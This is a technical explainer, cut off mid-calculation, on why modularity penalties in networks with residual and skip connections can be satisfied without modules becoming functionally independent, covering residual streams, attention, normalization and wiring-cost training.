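# How neural networks with residual and skip connections can satisfy modularity penalties without becoming modular

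## What modularity penalties ask for and what skip connections do

A modularity penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that increases the loss for connections between groups of neurons. Researchers add it hoping that each group, or module, will compute something on its own, so that a person can study one module without understanding the rest. In networks with skip connections, which include the transformers behind today's language models, information can travel between modules by routes that most of these penalties do not measure.

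A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It does this in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on the result, called its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights of a layer form a matrix W, with one entry for each pair of connected neurons. If an entry is near zero, the connection between that pair carries almost nothing.

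Training sets the weights. A loss function scores how wrong the network's outputs are on example data, and gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, over many thousands of steps. With a penalty, the quantity to lower becomes

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

where λ fixes how much task performance the researcher will trade for a lower penalty. Whatever the researcher meant by "modular" enters this procedure only through the formula. A connection that is missing from the formula costs nothing, however much information it carries.

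The people who want modular networks mostly want to understand how networks work inside. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) expresses the hope that engineers could make sense of a network by partitioning it into meaningful clusters. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) expect that people could investigate and control specialized modules separately, and that methods for finding the parts of a network behind some behaviour would have less to search. An engineer might also be able to edit or delete one ability and keep the others. Ordinary training produces little modularity. When Golechha and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split an image classifier into two groups, only about 60% of the squared weight fell inside the groups, compared with 50% for a random split.

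Three families of penalty are meant to improve on that. A wiring-cost penalty, such as the one in *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023), gives every neuron a position in space and adds to the loss each weight's size times the distance it spans. A clusterability penalty, the kind Golechha and colleagues use, assigns neurons to groups in advance and lowers the loss as more of the squared weight falls inside the groups. A spatial-layout penalty works on activations. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) puts the units of each layer of a language model on a grid and favours neighbours that respond alike, as an easily computed proxy for short wiring.

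### Plain layers and residual layers

A plain layer replaces its input:

x′ = f(Wx)

Three layers in a row without skip connections compute f(W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁x))). The input can reach the third layer only through W₁ and then W₂, so a penalty on the weights between neighbouring layers covers every path. Suppose a researcher divides the inputs and the neurons of every layer into groups A and B, and training drives all the weights between the groups to zero. The result is two separate networks, and nothing in A can affect B.

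A residual layer keeps its input and adds to it:

x′ = x + f(x)

Here f is everything inside the layer, including its weights, and the skip connection is the link that carries x around f. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the usual reason for this design, which is that the layer has to learn only the difference between its input and the desired output, so it can easily pass the input through unchanged. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used skip connections to train a network of 1,001 layers to 4.62% error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

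They also tried adding operations to the skip connection. In a 110-layer network, replacing the bare link with a learned one (a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same small matrix at every position in the image) raised the test error from 6.61% to 12.22%. This matters for modularity penalties because the learned link has weights to penalize, while the bare link, which trains well, has none.

Writing the update out twice shows what accumulates:

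x₁ = x₀ + f₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + f₂(x₁) = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁)

After L layers the result is

x_L = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + f_L(x_(L−1))

The sum still contains the original input and the output of every layer so far. The next layer receives the whole sum and can draw on any of them. He and colleagues point out that the last layer of a plain network instead holds one long product of matrices, if the non-linear functions are ignored.

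Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, treat a residual network as a collection of paths. At each layer a signal can go through f or around it, so n layers offer 2ⁿ paths from input to output, or eight for a three-layer network. When they deleted any single layer from a trained plain 15-layer network, its performance fell to chance. Removing one block from a trained 110-layer residual network barely changed its performance, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where performance dropped modestly. Half of the paths in a residual network survive any one deletion. This is a problem for modularity penalties because the weights between neighbouring layers no longer show all the ways neurons can affect one another. The first layer's output can reach the tenth directly, even if the eight layers in between contribute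 nothing.

### The residual stream as a shared channel

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a read matrix, and writes to it by multiplying a result by a write matrix and adding the product to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still uses this description.

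A neighbour-to-neighbour penalty misses what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. A virtual weight is the product of one layer's write matrix and a later layer's read matrix. For layers 1 and 9, it shows how strongly layer 9 takes in what layer 1 wrote. Every pair of layers has a virtual weight, but the network does not store it as a parameter, so a penalty applied to the stored matrices one at a time never includes it. What layer 1 wrote also stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

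The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single MLP layer (the ordinary neurons of a transformer, described below) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. With so many neurons sharing so few dimensions, it seems unlikely that each module would get its own dimensions unless something enforces it. The stream also has no natural axes. Leaving normalization aside, one could rotate the stream, rotate all the matrices that read from or write to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. A statement such as "the first hundred coordinates belong to module A" is therefore meaningless until the penalty or the architecture fixes the axes.

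The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why you cannot subtract module A's terms from the sum without changing other terms. Each layer computes its term by applying non-linear functions to the stream as it stands at that point, so a change to what layer 3 writes also changes what the later layers add.

### Attention and normalization

A transformer layer has two parts, and each adds its output to the stream. The MLP works on one token at a time and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream at that token, W₁ is the read matrix, W₂ is the write matrix, σ is the non-linear function, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants.

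Each attention layer has many heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. At every token, a head uses separate read matrices to compute three vectors from the stream: a query and a key, which are used only for matching, and a value, which holds the content to move. The head takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of each token it may attend to and divides by the square root of their dimension. Softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using those weights and writes the result to the stream through its write matrix.

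The head recomputes these attention weights for every input. They are activations, so a penalty on trained weights does not apply to them. The matching step also lets one module influence another without passing it any content. If module A changes a query, the head takes its values from different tokens, and module B receives different values.

Normalization layers rescale the stream before it enters each part. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the usual update for such a transformer, which for either part amounts to x′ = x + f(Norm(x)). The common variant RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first and adds a learned constant at the end.

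Dividing by the root mean square makes each normalized coordinate depend on all the others. Take a stream of four coordinates, (3, 3, 1, 1), with the first two belonging to module A and the last two to module B, and set the learned factors to one. The root mean square is about 2.24, so B's inputs are each 0.45. If A doubles its values to 6, the root mean square rises to 4.30 and B's inputs fall to 0.23. They have roughly halved, although no weight joins the two modules. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that this shared scale makes each component affect almost every component after it.

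Much of the literature leaves normalization out of the formulas. Elhage and colleagues do so, as do Barez and colleagues, reasoning that it amounts to a constant rescaling for any given input. This is fair for describing a single run, but it is a poor assumption for predicting how changing A affects B, because the constant changes too. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error in estimates of each attention head's direct contribution to GPT-2 Small's output. Holding the scale fixed made the estimates wrong by about half the size of the true effect, on average.

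### Separate in structure, independent in function

A modularity penalty that measures only the direct weights between two modules is zero when those weights are zero. In a network with skip connections, the modules can still interact through the residual stream. One module adds its output to the stream and the other reads from it, so a change in the first can change what the second computes.

Structural separation means that there are few or weak connections between modules, as measured on the weights. Functional independence means that changing or removing one module does not change what the other does. Modularity penalties act on structure or on the layout of activity, but the people who use them mostly want functional independence.

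The evidence on whether structural modularity makes modules function independently is not encouraging. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built a toy network of two modules with 25 neurons each. Each module saw its own handwritten digit and needed roughly one bit from the other to determine whether the two digits had the same parity. Béna and Goodman then varied the fraction of possible connections between the modules. The standard measure of structural modularity cannot exceed 0.5 in this set-up, and a score of 0.4 already means that only one in nine of the possible cross-connections exists. Networks above 0.4 still showed only weak specialization, which rose sharply only near the maximum. The network is tiny and specialization is not quite the same as independence, but the result shows that a network can score high on structural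 modularity with little specialization.

Liu and colleagues ran into a different gap, between having distinct modules and being able to remove one without breaking the network. Their wiring-cost penalty produced a network for modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59) with three modules distinct enough to see in a drawing of the weights. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The other two may well have kept computing exactly what they had before, but the answer depended on all three, in something like a vote.

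Reports on clusterability conflict. Golechha and colleagues found single clusters in an image classifier that were necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability hurt accuracy and did not give the modules meaningful roles. Until someone explains the difference, a clusterability score can justify testing a network's modules but cannot replace the test.

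### A route left open, a route used, and a route used because of the penalty

When a modularity penalty doesn't count a skip connection, the conclusion that the network cheated combines three findings that need different evidence.

A penalty leaves a route open if one module can affect another without passing through a penalized weight. Anyone can check for this before training by examining the penalty's formula and the network's architecture.

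Experiments are needed to show whether the trained network uses the route, because an available route can go almost unused. Every layer of Llama 3.1 70B can read what every earlier layer wrote. But when Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers while the model worked through ten school mathematics problems, skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the computations of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half. *Talking Heads* gives direct evidence of use in the two language models it examines, where earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them.

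The claim that the penalty made the network use the route more is the hardest to support. It is plausible, because a network that can carry the same signal over a penalized weight or an unpenalized skip connection can lower its total loss, without changing its task loss, by using the skip connection. But transformers share many components across tasks even without such a penalty. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) knocked out the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for one task in five ordinary language models. Other tasks lost almost as much accuracy as the target task. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing the components and 5.4 with another. Heavy communication between the modules of a penalized network could therefore have occurred without the penalty.

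Determining whether the penalty causes rerouting requires a second network with the same architecture, data and settings, except that λ is zero. Rathi and colleagues trained one for their language model. It reached a validation loss of 2.966, against 3.075 with the penalty, and they used it to compare performance on language tasks and resemblance to brain recordings. A test for rerouting would train both networks from several random initializations, block the route the penalty doesn't cover, and check whether performance drops more in the penalized networks.

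## Listing every route between two modules

Before training with a modularity penalty, a researcher can use only the network's equations and the penalty's formula to work out how module A could affect module B in ways the penalty doesn't cover. The researcher first assigns every stream coordinate, MLP neuron and attention head to one module, keeping the assignment the same in every layer. They then go through each operation in one run of the network and check whether changing a number in A could change a number in B. If it could, they add the operation to a table and note whether the penalty applies to it.

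For a transformer, the list of operations is short. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard equations, whose only operations are attention, the MLPs, normalization, an embedding matrix and an output matrix. The embedding matrix turns each token into its first stream vector, and the output matrix turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token. Anything that passes from A to B has to go through one of these operations.

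The table covers two penalties, one on the MLP layers' read matrices alone and one on both their read and write matrices. The last row applies to convolutional networks.

| Route from A to B | Most it can carry | Penalty on MLP read matrices | Penalty on all MLP matrices | Change that would charge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's neurons read A's coordinates | All of A's coordinates | Charges it | Charges it | None needed |
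| A's neurons write into B's coordinates | One number per coordinate of B, at every token | Leaves it open | Charges it | Charge write matrices, or each write matrix times each later read matrix |
| Attention values and output | One number per internal dimension of the head | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Charge the product of the value and write matrices |
| Attention pattern | A choice among values B already holds | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Give each head an owner and charge its weights on the other module's coordinates |
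| Normalization | One positive factor per token at each normalization | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Charge variation in the scale, since there is no weight to charge |
| Output layer, then embedding of the generated token | One token per step | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Charge output weights, or test on fixed text |
| Skip between channels with different owners | Every number in the channel | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Keep one owner along the whole skip |

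Some designs need extra rows. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router reads the stream and chooses which of several MLPs to apply, so A can change which MLP processes B's coordinates. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values, and those heads may belong to different modules.

The finished table is worth checking by computer. The test uses an untrained copy of the network, with every penalized cross-module weight set to zero and the other weights left random. It runs this copy on the same text before and after changing A's coordinates. If any of B's numbers change, a route from A to B is still open.

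### Writing through an MLP layer

A residual stream with two coordinates is enough to illustrate the routes. Coordinate 1 belongs to module A and coordinate 2 to module B, and each MLP layer has one neuron per module. The numbers are illustrative, and the example starts with a network that has no normalization.

Layer 1 reads with the identity matrix, so A's neuron receives coordinate 1 and B's neuron receives coordinate 2. After ReLU, A's neuron writes with weight 1 into B's coordinate. For the input (3, 0):

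neurons after ReLU: (3, 0)

update to the stream: (0, 3)

new stream: (3, 0) + (0, 3) = (3, 3)

Layer 2 also reads with the identity matrix, so B's neuron there fires at 3. Removing A's neuron from layer 1 leaves the stream at (3, 0), so B's neuron in layer 2 fires at 0. B's activity depends entirely on A, yet neither read matrix has any weight between the modules. The n-cut, which compares the weight leaving each group with all the weight attached to it, is zero if the graph contains only the read matrices.

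A penalty can close this route by applying to every write weight that joins a neuron of one module to a coordinate of the other, but this is stricter than necessary. Suppose A's neuron writes along (1, 1), adding equally to both coordinates, while B's neuron in a later layer reads along (1, −1), the difference between them. The dot product is zero, so nothing passes from A to B, but a penalty on individual entries would still penalize both neurons' weights.

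Penalizing the virtual weights instead (the product of each write matrix and each later read matrix) gives the right answer in this case. Rotating the stream doesn't change the penalty, so there is no need to fix the axes first. The drawback is the number of products, since a 50-layer network has 1,225 pairs of layers.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses a normalized version of this product to score every pair of components in seven language models. For a write matrix W and a read matrix R, the coupling coefficient is

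C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the reader takes in none of the directions that the writer uses, and 1 if both use a single direction and it is the same one. For A's neuron in layer 1 and B's neuron in layer 2 of the example, C is 1. If the two matrices have random orientations, C² averages 1/d in a stream of d dimensions, which gives a penalty a natural baseline.

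Because C divides by the sizes of the matrices, a network can't lower it just by shrinking them. Normalization makes each layer insensitive to the overall size of the stream, so a network could shrink its embedding and everything its layers write by the same factor and still compute the same function. A penalty on ‖RW‖ alone would fall, even though A would affect B exactly as much as before. But C also stays the same when training weakens A's writes relative to everything else in the stream, so a researcher may want to track both C and ‖RW‖.

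### Attention values and attention patterns

Even if every MLP matrix is block-diagonal, so that it joins A only to A and B only to B, an attention head can still carry information from A to B. For example, its value matrix can read coordinate 1 with weight 1, and its write matrix can add the result to coordinate 2 with weight 1. If a token attends only to itself, its stream goes from (3, 0) to (3, 3), as it did with the MLP. If it attends to an earlier token instead, B receives A's number from that token.

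The value matrix maps A's coordinate into the head's internal vector, which belongs to no module, and the write matrix maps that vector into B's coordinate. Only their product, the value-output matrix, has a weight from coordinate 1 to coordinate 2, so the penalty has to apply to the product. A head can pass on as many independent numbers as its internal vector has dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, each head's internal vector has 64 dimensions, so the twelve heads of one layer could together fill all 768 dimensions of the stream.

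The attention pattern is harder to charge. Change the head so that it reads values only from B's coordinate and writes only to B's coordinate, while its query and key read only A's. Let two earlier tokens have the streams (1, 1) and (−1, 5), so that their B values are 1 and 5. A third token, where A's coordinate is a, attends to these two. The scores are a and −a, and softmax turns them into weights:

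a = 5: almost all the weight goes to the first token, and B receives about 1

a = 0: the weights are equal, and B receives 3

a = −5: almost all the weight goes to the second token, and B receives about 5

A determines what B receives through this head, even though the query-key matrix connects A only to A and the value-output matrix connects B only to B. A penalty on the off-diagonal blocks of both matrices would therefore be zero. Assigning each head to a module fixes this. If this head is assigned to B, the penalty applies to its query and key weights on A's coordinate, which now count as cross-module weights, and if it is assigned to A, the penalty applies to its value and write weights. The same rule covers the value route, since an assigned head can't read from one module and write to another without being penalized.

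A's influence by this route is limited because the head returns a weighted average of values that B already holds. In the example, A can choose anything between 1 and 5, but not 6. If the two B values were equal, A's choice would make no difference. Picking one token out of 1,024 conveys at most ten bits, though blends of several tokens can convey more. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (2026) describes a related limit. At any one token, a transformer can switch its existing connections on and off, by whole heads, but cannot rewire them. These limits apply to one head at one token, and a model has many heads and processes many tokens.

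An earlier component can change an attention score through the query, the key, or both. Wang shows that the coupling through both is never larger than the coupling through either alone, so a penalty needs a query term and a key term for each pair of heads, but no joint term. The query and key terms are worth including because in GPT-2 Small, 61% of head pairs have a coupling well above chance through the query and 55% through the key, compared with 25% through the values. A penalty on only the value-output matrices would miss the query and key connections, for which this model's heads are most often aligned.

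These percentages come from the weights alone and show which channels are possible. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives a method for seeing what a model does on a given input. The method takes one case of a head attending from one token to another and finds the earlier contributions that caused it.

### Normalization

Dividing the two-coordinate stream by its root mean square lets module A change module B's input even when every weight between the modules is zero. If both coordinates are 1, the root mean square is 1, and the next layer receives 1 for B. If A's coordinate rises to 7 while B's stays at 1, the root mean square becomes √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, and the next layer receives 0.2 for B.

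At each token, this passes one positive factor that scales all coordinates equally. A can make B's inputs smaller or larger, but cannot change their signs or the ratios between them. How much A can scale them depends on its share of the stream. In a stream of 1,000 coordinates, all of size 1, doubling ten of them lowers the rest by only 1.5%. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which shifts B's coordinates whenever A's change. Baroni and colleagues point out that one can fold the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, where a penalty could count it, but that the division has to stay.

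Trained language models make use of the normalization scale, even though it is only one factor per token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last layer that have unusually large weights but write almost entirely into directions that the output matrix maps close to zero. Their virtual weights make them look nearly disconnected from the output. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, with the normalization scale either free to change or held fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six of the unusual neurons in GPT-2 Small. These neurons enlarge the stream, which shrinks all the output scores together and makes the model less confident, mostly without changing which token scores highest. Stolfo and colleagues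 found such neurons in five model families, including the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2.

Baroni and colleagues later confirmed the mechanism by fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium with a fixed scale in place of normalization. Averaging out the three strongest of these neurons then had no effect on the model's loss. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce neurons that work mainly through the scale. But the evidence concerns single neurons acting on the output, and none of these models had a modularity penalty, so it doesn't show that modules would communicate this way or that a penalty would make them do so.

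The scale can also hide the effect of removing something. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the output of single attention heads with their output on unrelated text, and found that later parts of the network often made up for some of the loss. They attribute possibly 30% of this compensation to the normalization scale alone. If S is the scale before the replacement and S′ the scale after it, and nothing else in the network responds, the score of the correct next token changes by

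(S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution

Suppose the old score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The head appears less than half as important as its contribution of 0.5, because the smaller scale amplifies all the other contributions.

The limit of one factor per step does not carry over to a deep network. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* that a network with only three neurons per layer, and LayerNorm as its only non-linear operation, can fit any labelling of m examples if it has a number of layers proportional to m. The proof assumes that the weights between normalizations can be chosen freely, which would not be true in a penalized network. Still, it shows that a long sequence of normalizations cannot be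 treated as mere rescaling.

A weight penalty has nothing to charge here, but a penalty on activations does. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from GPT-2, they kept training stable with an extra loss term,

λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the stream at one token and σ̂ is its average over most tokens. Used as part of a modularity penalty, this would leave A less room to vary the scale. It would also charge B for varying the scale by itself, which is harmless. They applied it only at the last normalization, whereas a modularity penalty would need it at every one. Normalizing each module's coordinates separately would remove the route altogether.

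### Embedding and output layers

The embedding matrix can write a token's identity into both modules' coordinates. A and B will then be active together, but this is not a route, because changing A afterwards does not affect B. Correlated activity is therefore poor evidence of communication, even in late layers. In GPT-2 Small, Wang finds that the share of neurons with above-chance alignment to the embedding exceeds the share below chance by 8 percentage points in the first layer and by 88 in the last.

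When a model generates text, module A can affect module B through the output layer, which combines their work. Suppose the score for "yes" is the sum of the two coordinates and the score for "no" is zero. With the stream at (3, −1), "yes" scores 2 and the model writes "yes". If A's coordinate is zero instead, "yes" scores −1 and the model writes "no". That word becomes the next input, so B receives a different embedding.

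Each pass round this loop carries one token, which is at most about 16 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, but this adds up to a lot over a long answer. Penalizing output weights so that each token's score depends on only one module would reduce how much information the loop carries. It would also stop the modules from contributing to the same answer, which is often the reason for having both in one network. The loop is easier to deal with during testing, because if the network receives the same fixed text with and without A, A's effect on the output cannot return as input.

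### Skips in convolutional networks

The neurons of a convolutional network are grouped into channels, and each channel applies one small filter at every position in the image. A bare skip connection adds channel 7 of an earlier layer to channel 7 of a later one. If channel 7 belongs to the same module in both layers, this connection carries nothing between modules.

A skip connection can carry information between modules when a clustering algorithm assigns channels to modules separately in each layer. In the two-coordinate example, suppose coordinate 1 belongs to A in layer 1 and to B in layer 2. The skip then passes the value 3 from A to B unchanged, even if every stored weight between the modules is zero. Because the skip copies whole channels, 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid can carry up to 65,536 numbers between modules for each image.

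Adding the skip to the graph as a link of weight 1 would correct a modularity score, but adding it to a penalty would not affect training, because the link is constant and its gradient is zero. A penalty has to either keep each channel assigned to the same module along the whole skip or penalize the learned weights at either end. Some skips contain weights, such as the 1×1 convolutions that many networks use where the image shrinks, and the penalty can include those directly. In other designs, a long skip concatenates an early layer's channels with a later layer's inputs instead of adding them. The later layer has learned weights for those extra channels, but a formula that covers only neighbouring layers will omit them.

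These choices also affect how to read published scores. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* measures both VGG networks, which have no skip connections, and ResNets, which rely on them. Comparing their scores makes sense only if the reader knows which links the graph contains.

### Narrow channels in trained transformers

The capacities in the table are upper limits, and components of trained transformers sometimes use far less to communicate. *Talking Heads* gave an early demonstration by studying how attention heads in GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers already knew that inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use the attention-pattern route to influence a mover head in layer 9, changing its query so that it attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

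The study split each inhibition head's value-output matrix into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction of the stream and writes to one direction. In each head, one component was coupled to the mover head far more strongly than the others were. Deleting that component generally lowered the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%. Setting a head's output to different points along that direction made the mover head switch between the first name and the second, regardless of what the names were. The signal is therefore one-dimensional and interpretable. The study found a similar two-dimensional channel through the values, but none through the keys.

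This affects how the penalty should be written. *Talking Heads* found that coupling scores for whole matrices were too noisy to pick out these heads, and the formula for C suggests one reason. Suppose a writer and a reader each use 64 directions with equal strength, share exactly one of them, and have all their other directions at right angles to each other. Then C² is 1/64 × 1/64, or about 0.0002, while the chance level in GPT-2 Small's stream is 1/768, or about 0.0013. A perfect one-dimensional channel would therefore score below chance, and a penalty on only above-chance coupling would miss it. The penalty could instead use the largest singular value of RW (the most that it stretches any unit vector), divided by the product of the largest singular values of R and W. This ratio would be 1 for the channel above and roughly 0.55 for random matrices of the same shape.

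Whole-matrix scores can still be useful. By comparing each pair of heads only with similar pairs, Wang selected 1,051 connections in GPT-2 Small and used them to sort the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that experiments had linked to copying repeated text. Replacing the outputs of all 30 with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of the same size. The median connection spanned five layers, so a penalty on neighbouring layers alone would have missed most of these connections.

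A defender of modularity penalties could reply that some communication between modules is fine. Modules in a computer program pass data through defined interfaces, and programmers still understand them one at a time. Similarly, if A affects B only through one direction of the residual stream, and researchers know what that direction means, they can study B by treating the signal as another input. This seems right in principle, and the inhibition signal comes close to such an interface.

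A channel with few dimensions may still carry a lot of information. *Talking Heads* also gave GPT-2 Small a list of objects followed by the same list with one missing, and asked for the missing object. Moving the inhibition signal within just three dimensions was enough to direct the mover head to particular items in lists of up to about nine. With longer lists, the regions for different items began to break up.

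A narrow channel may also serve many purposes. Wang deleted two directions of the stream from each of six models, choosing directions that many heads share and that carry information about position. This destroyed 82–96% of the models' ability to copy repeated text, but it also raised their loss on ordinary text by between 1.3 and 9.7. With an increase of 1.3, a model typically gives the correct next token about a quarter of the probability it gave before. Deleting two random directions raised the loss by at most 0.2. Treating the two chosen directions as an interface for copying would therefore miss much of what depends on them.

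A researcher who wants to allow a channel can add a table entry naming the coordinates that A and B may share and what they should carry. The penalty would then apply to everything except those coordinates. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) goes further by building limits on mixing into the architecture. The penalty approach works only if the table also lists every other route. If it omits a normalization layer, for example, A and B have a second channel that the penalty doesn't cover.

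## Writing a wiring-cost penalty for a network with a residual stream

A wiring cost penalizes long connections, so neurons that work together should end up near each other without anyone assigning them to modules in advance. The best-known version is Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023 for plain networks and adapted to transformers in an appendix. The transformer version penalizes attention weights as well as MLP weights. But the residual stream and normalization give a network several ways to lower the penalty without making its modules any more separate.

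### Positions, cost and swaps

BIMT stacks the layers at a vertical spacing of y* and spreads the neurons of each layer evenly over a width A. The length d of a connection is the horizontal gap between its two neurons plus y*. The penalty multiplies each weight's size by this length and charges each bias b as if it were a connection of length y*:

wiring cost = Σ d × |w| + Σ y* × |b|

If A is zero, all connections have the same length, and the formula becomes the ordinary L1 penalty, which makes a network sparse but does not encourage local connections. For their transformer, Liu and colleagues set A = 2 and y* = 0.5. A connection straight up then has length 0.5 and one across the full width has length about 2.5, so the penalty for the same weight is about five times as large on the longer connection.

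Gradient descent can shrink the weight of a long connection, but it can't move a neuron to make the connection shorter. Suppose a useful neuron sits at the left edge, and its one input and one output are at the right edge, each connected with weight 1. Each connection adds 2.5 to the penalty, for a total of 5.0, and shrinking the weights would hurt performance on the task. Swapping the neuron and its weights with an idle neuron at the right edge lowers the penalty to 1.0 without changing what the network computes.

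BIMT makes such swaps every 200 training steps. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. For each of the top 30, it makes the swap within the layer that lowers the cost most, if any swap lowers it.

The drop in performance varied by task. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, while on one of the mathematical formulas the loss rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013. The layout also depends heavily on initialization. In the modular addition network, adding noise of size 10⁻⁶ to the initial weights noticeably changed the connections from the second layer to the output, although the modules mostly stayed in the same places. Comparing wiring-cost networks therefore requires several training runs for each setting.

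### Does it make circuits easier to find?

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether BIMT helps an automated search for circuits, the parts of a network that are enough to produce some behaviour. He trained a digit classifier in five ways: without a penalty, with L1 alone, with L1 plus distances, with L1 plus swaps, and with all three (BIMT). The search ran each network on a digit such as 3 while copying in one neuron's activation from a run on an 8. If the output moved towards the output for 8, the neuron counted as part of a circuit for detecting closed loops. A second search looked for a circuit that detects straight lines.

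| Training | Gap between circuit and full network, loops | Gap, lines | Share of connections in the loop circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7% |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 3.7% |
| L1 and distances | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.8% |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4% |

The gap is the difference between the circuit's output scores and the full network's, so lower is better. BIMT had the smallest gap on both tasks, but most of the improvement over the unpenalized network came from L1 alone. For lines, the difference between BIMT and L1 is well within the margin of error. Searching the BIMT network was only about 2% faster than searching the unpenalized one, and training with swaps took roughly 1.5 times the memory.

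The margins of error also leave out the largest source of doubt, which is how much BIMT networks differ from one training run to the next. Nainani calculated the margins by resampling test images for one trained network of each kind. One would also expect smaller circuits from a network that is sparser to begin with. The classifier was a plain network, so the experiment has no bearing on skip connections.

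### The transformer version

For transformers, Liu and colleagues apply the wiring-cost penalty to every trained matrix that multiplies a vector: both matrices of each MLP, the query, key, value and write matrices of each attention layer, and the embedding and output matrices. They leave out softmax and the dot product of queries and keys, which have no trained weights.

Swapping is more restricted than in a plain network. Neurons in an attention head can swap only with others in the same head, though whole heads in the same layer can also swap. The coordinates of the residual stream must keep the same order throughout the network, because the skip connection adds each coordinate of one layer to the same coordinate of the next. Liu and colleagues removed LayerNorm because they reasoned that normalizing the activations works against sparsity. They report that this worked fine in a two-layer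 transformer and leave a more principled treatment to future work.

The one transformer experiment in the BIMT paper used a stream of 32 coordinates and a single attention head per layer. The network received one example, x₁ and y₁ = wx₁, and was trained to predict wx for a new x without being given w. λ rose in four steps from 0.001 to 0.3 during training. The final loss was 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is small but two and a half times the loss of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ without BIMT. Few neurons remained active, and some of those after the second residual connection carried information about w, though no single one determined it.

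This shows that a small transformer can still do its task under a wiring cost that covers all its matrices. The experiment did not test whether the penalty made the network send more through its skip connections.

### What the skip connection makes cheap

A skip connection has no trained weight, so its wiring cost is zero. In a plain network, carrying a number unchanged up ten layers takes ten weights whose product is 1. The penalty is lowest when all ten connections run straight up with a weight of 1. Each then adds 0.5, for a total of 5.0. In a residual network, the number stays in its coordinate without adding to the penalty until some layer reads it.

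If the coordinate belongs to the module that wrote the number, this is harmless in itself, because the signal never leaves the module. But connecting a neuron in the first layer to a distant module then incurs the same penalty in the tenth layer as in the second.

Sideways movement through the stream isn't free, but it can cost less than the distances suggest. Suppose a neuron in module A writes straight up into a coordinate, over a distance of 0.5, and a neuron in module B reads that coordinate over a distance of 2.5. The strength of the link is the write weight w times the read weight r. For a strength of 1:

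equal weights, w = r = 1: cost = 0.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 1 = 3.0

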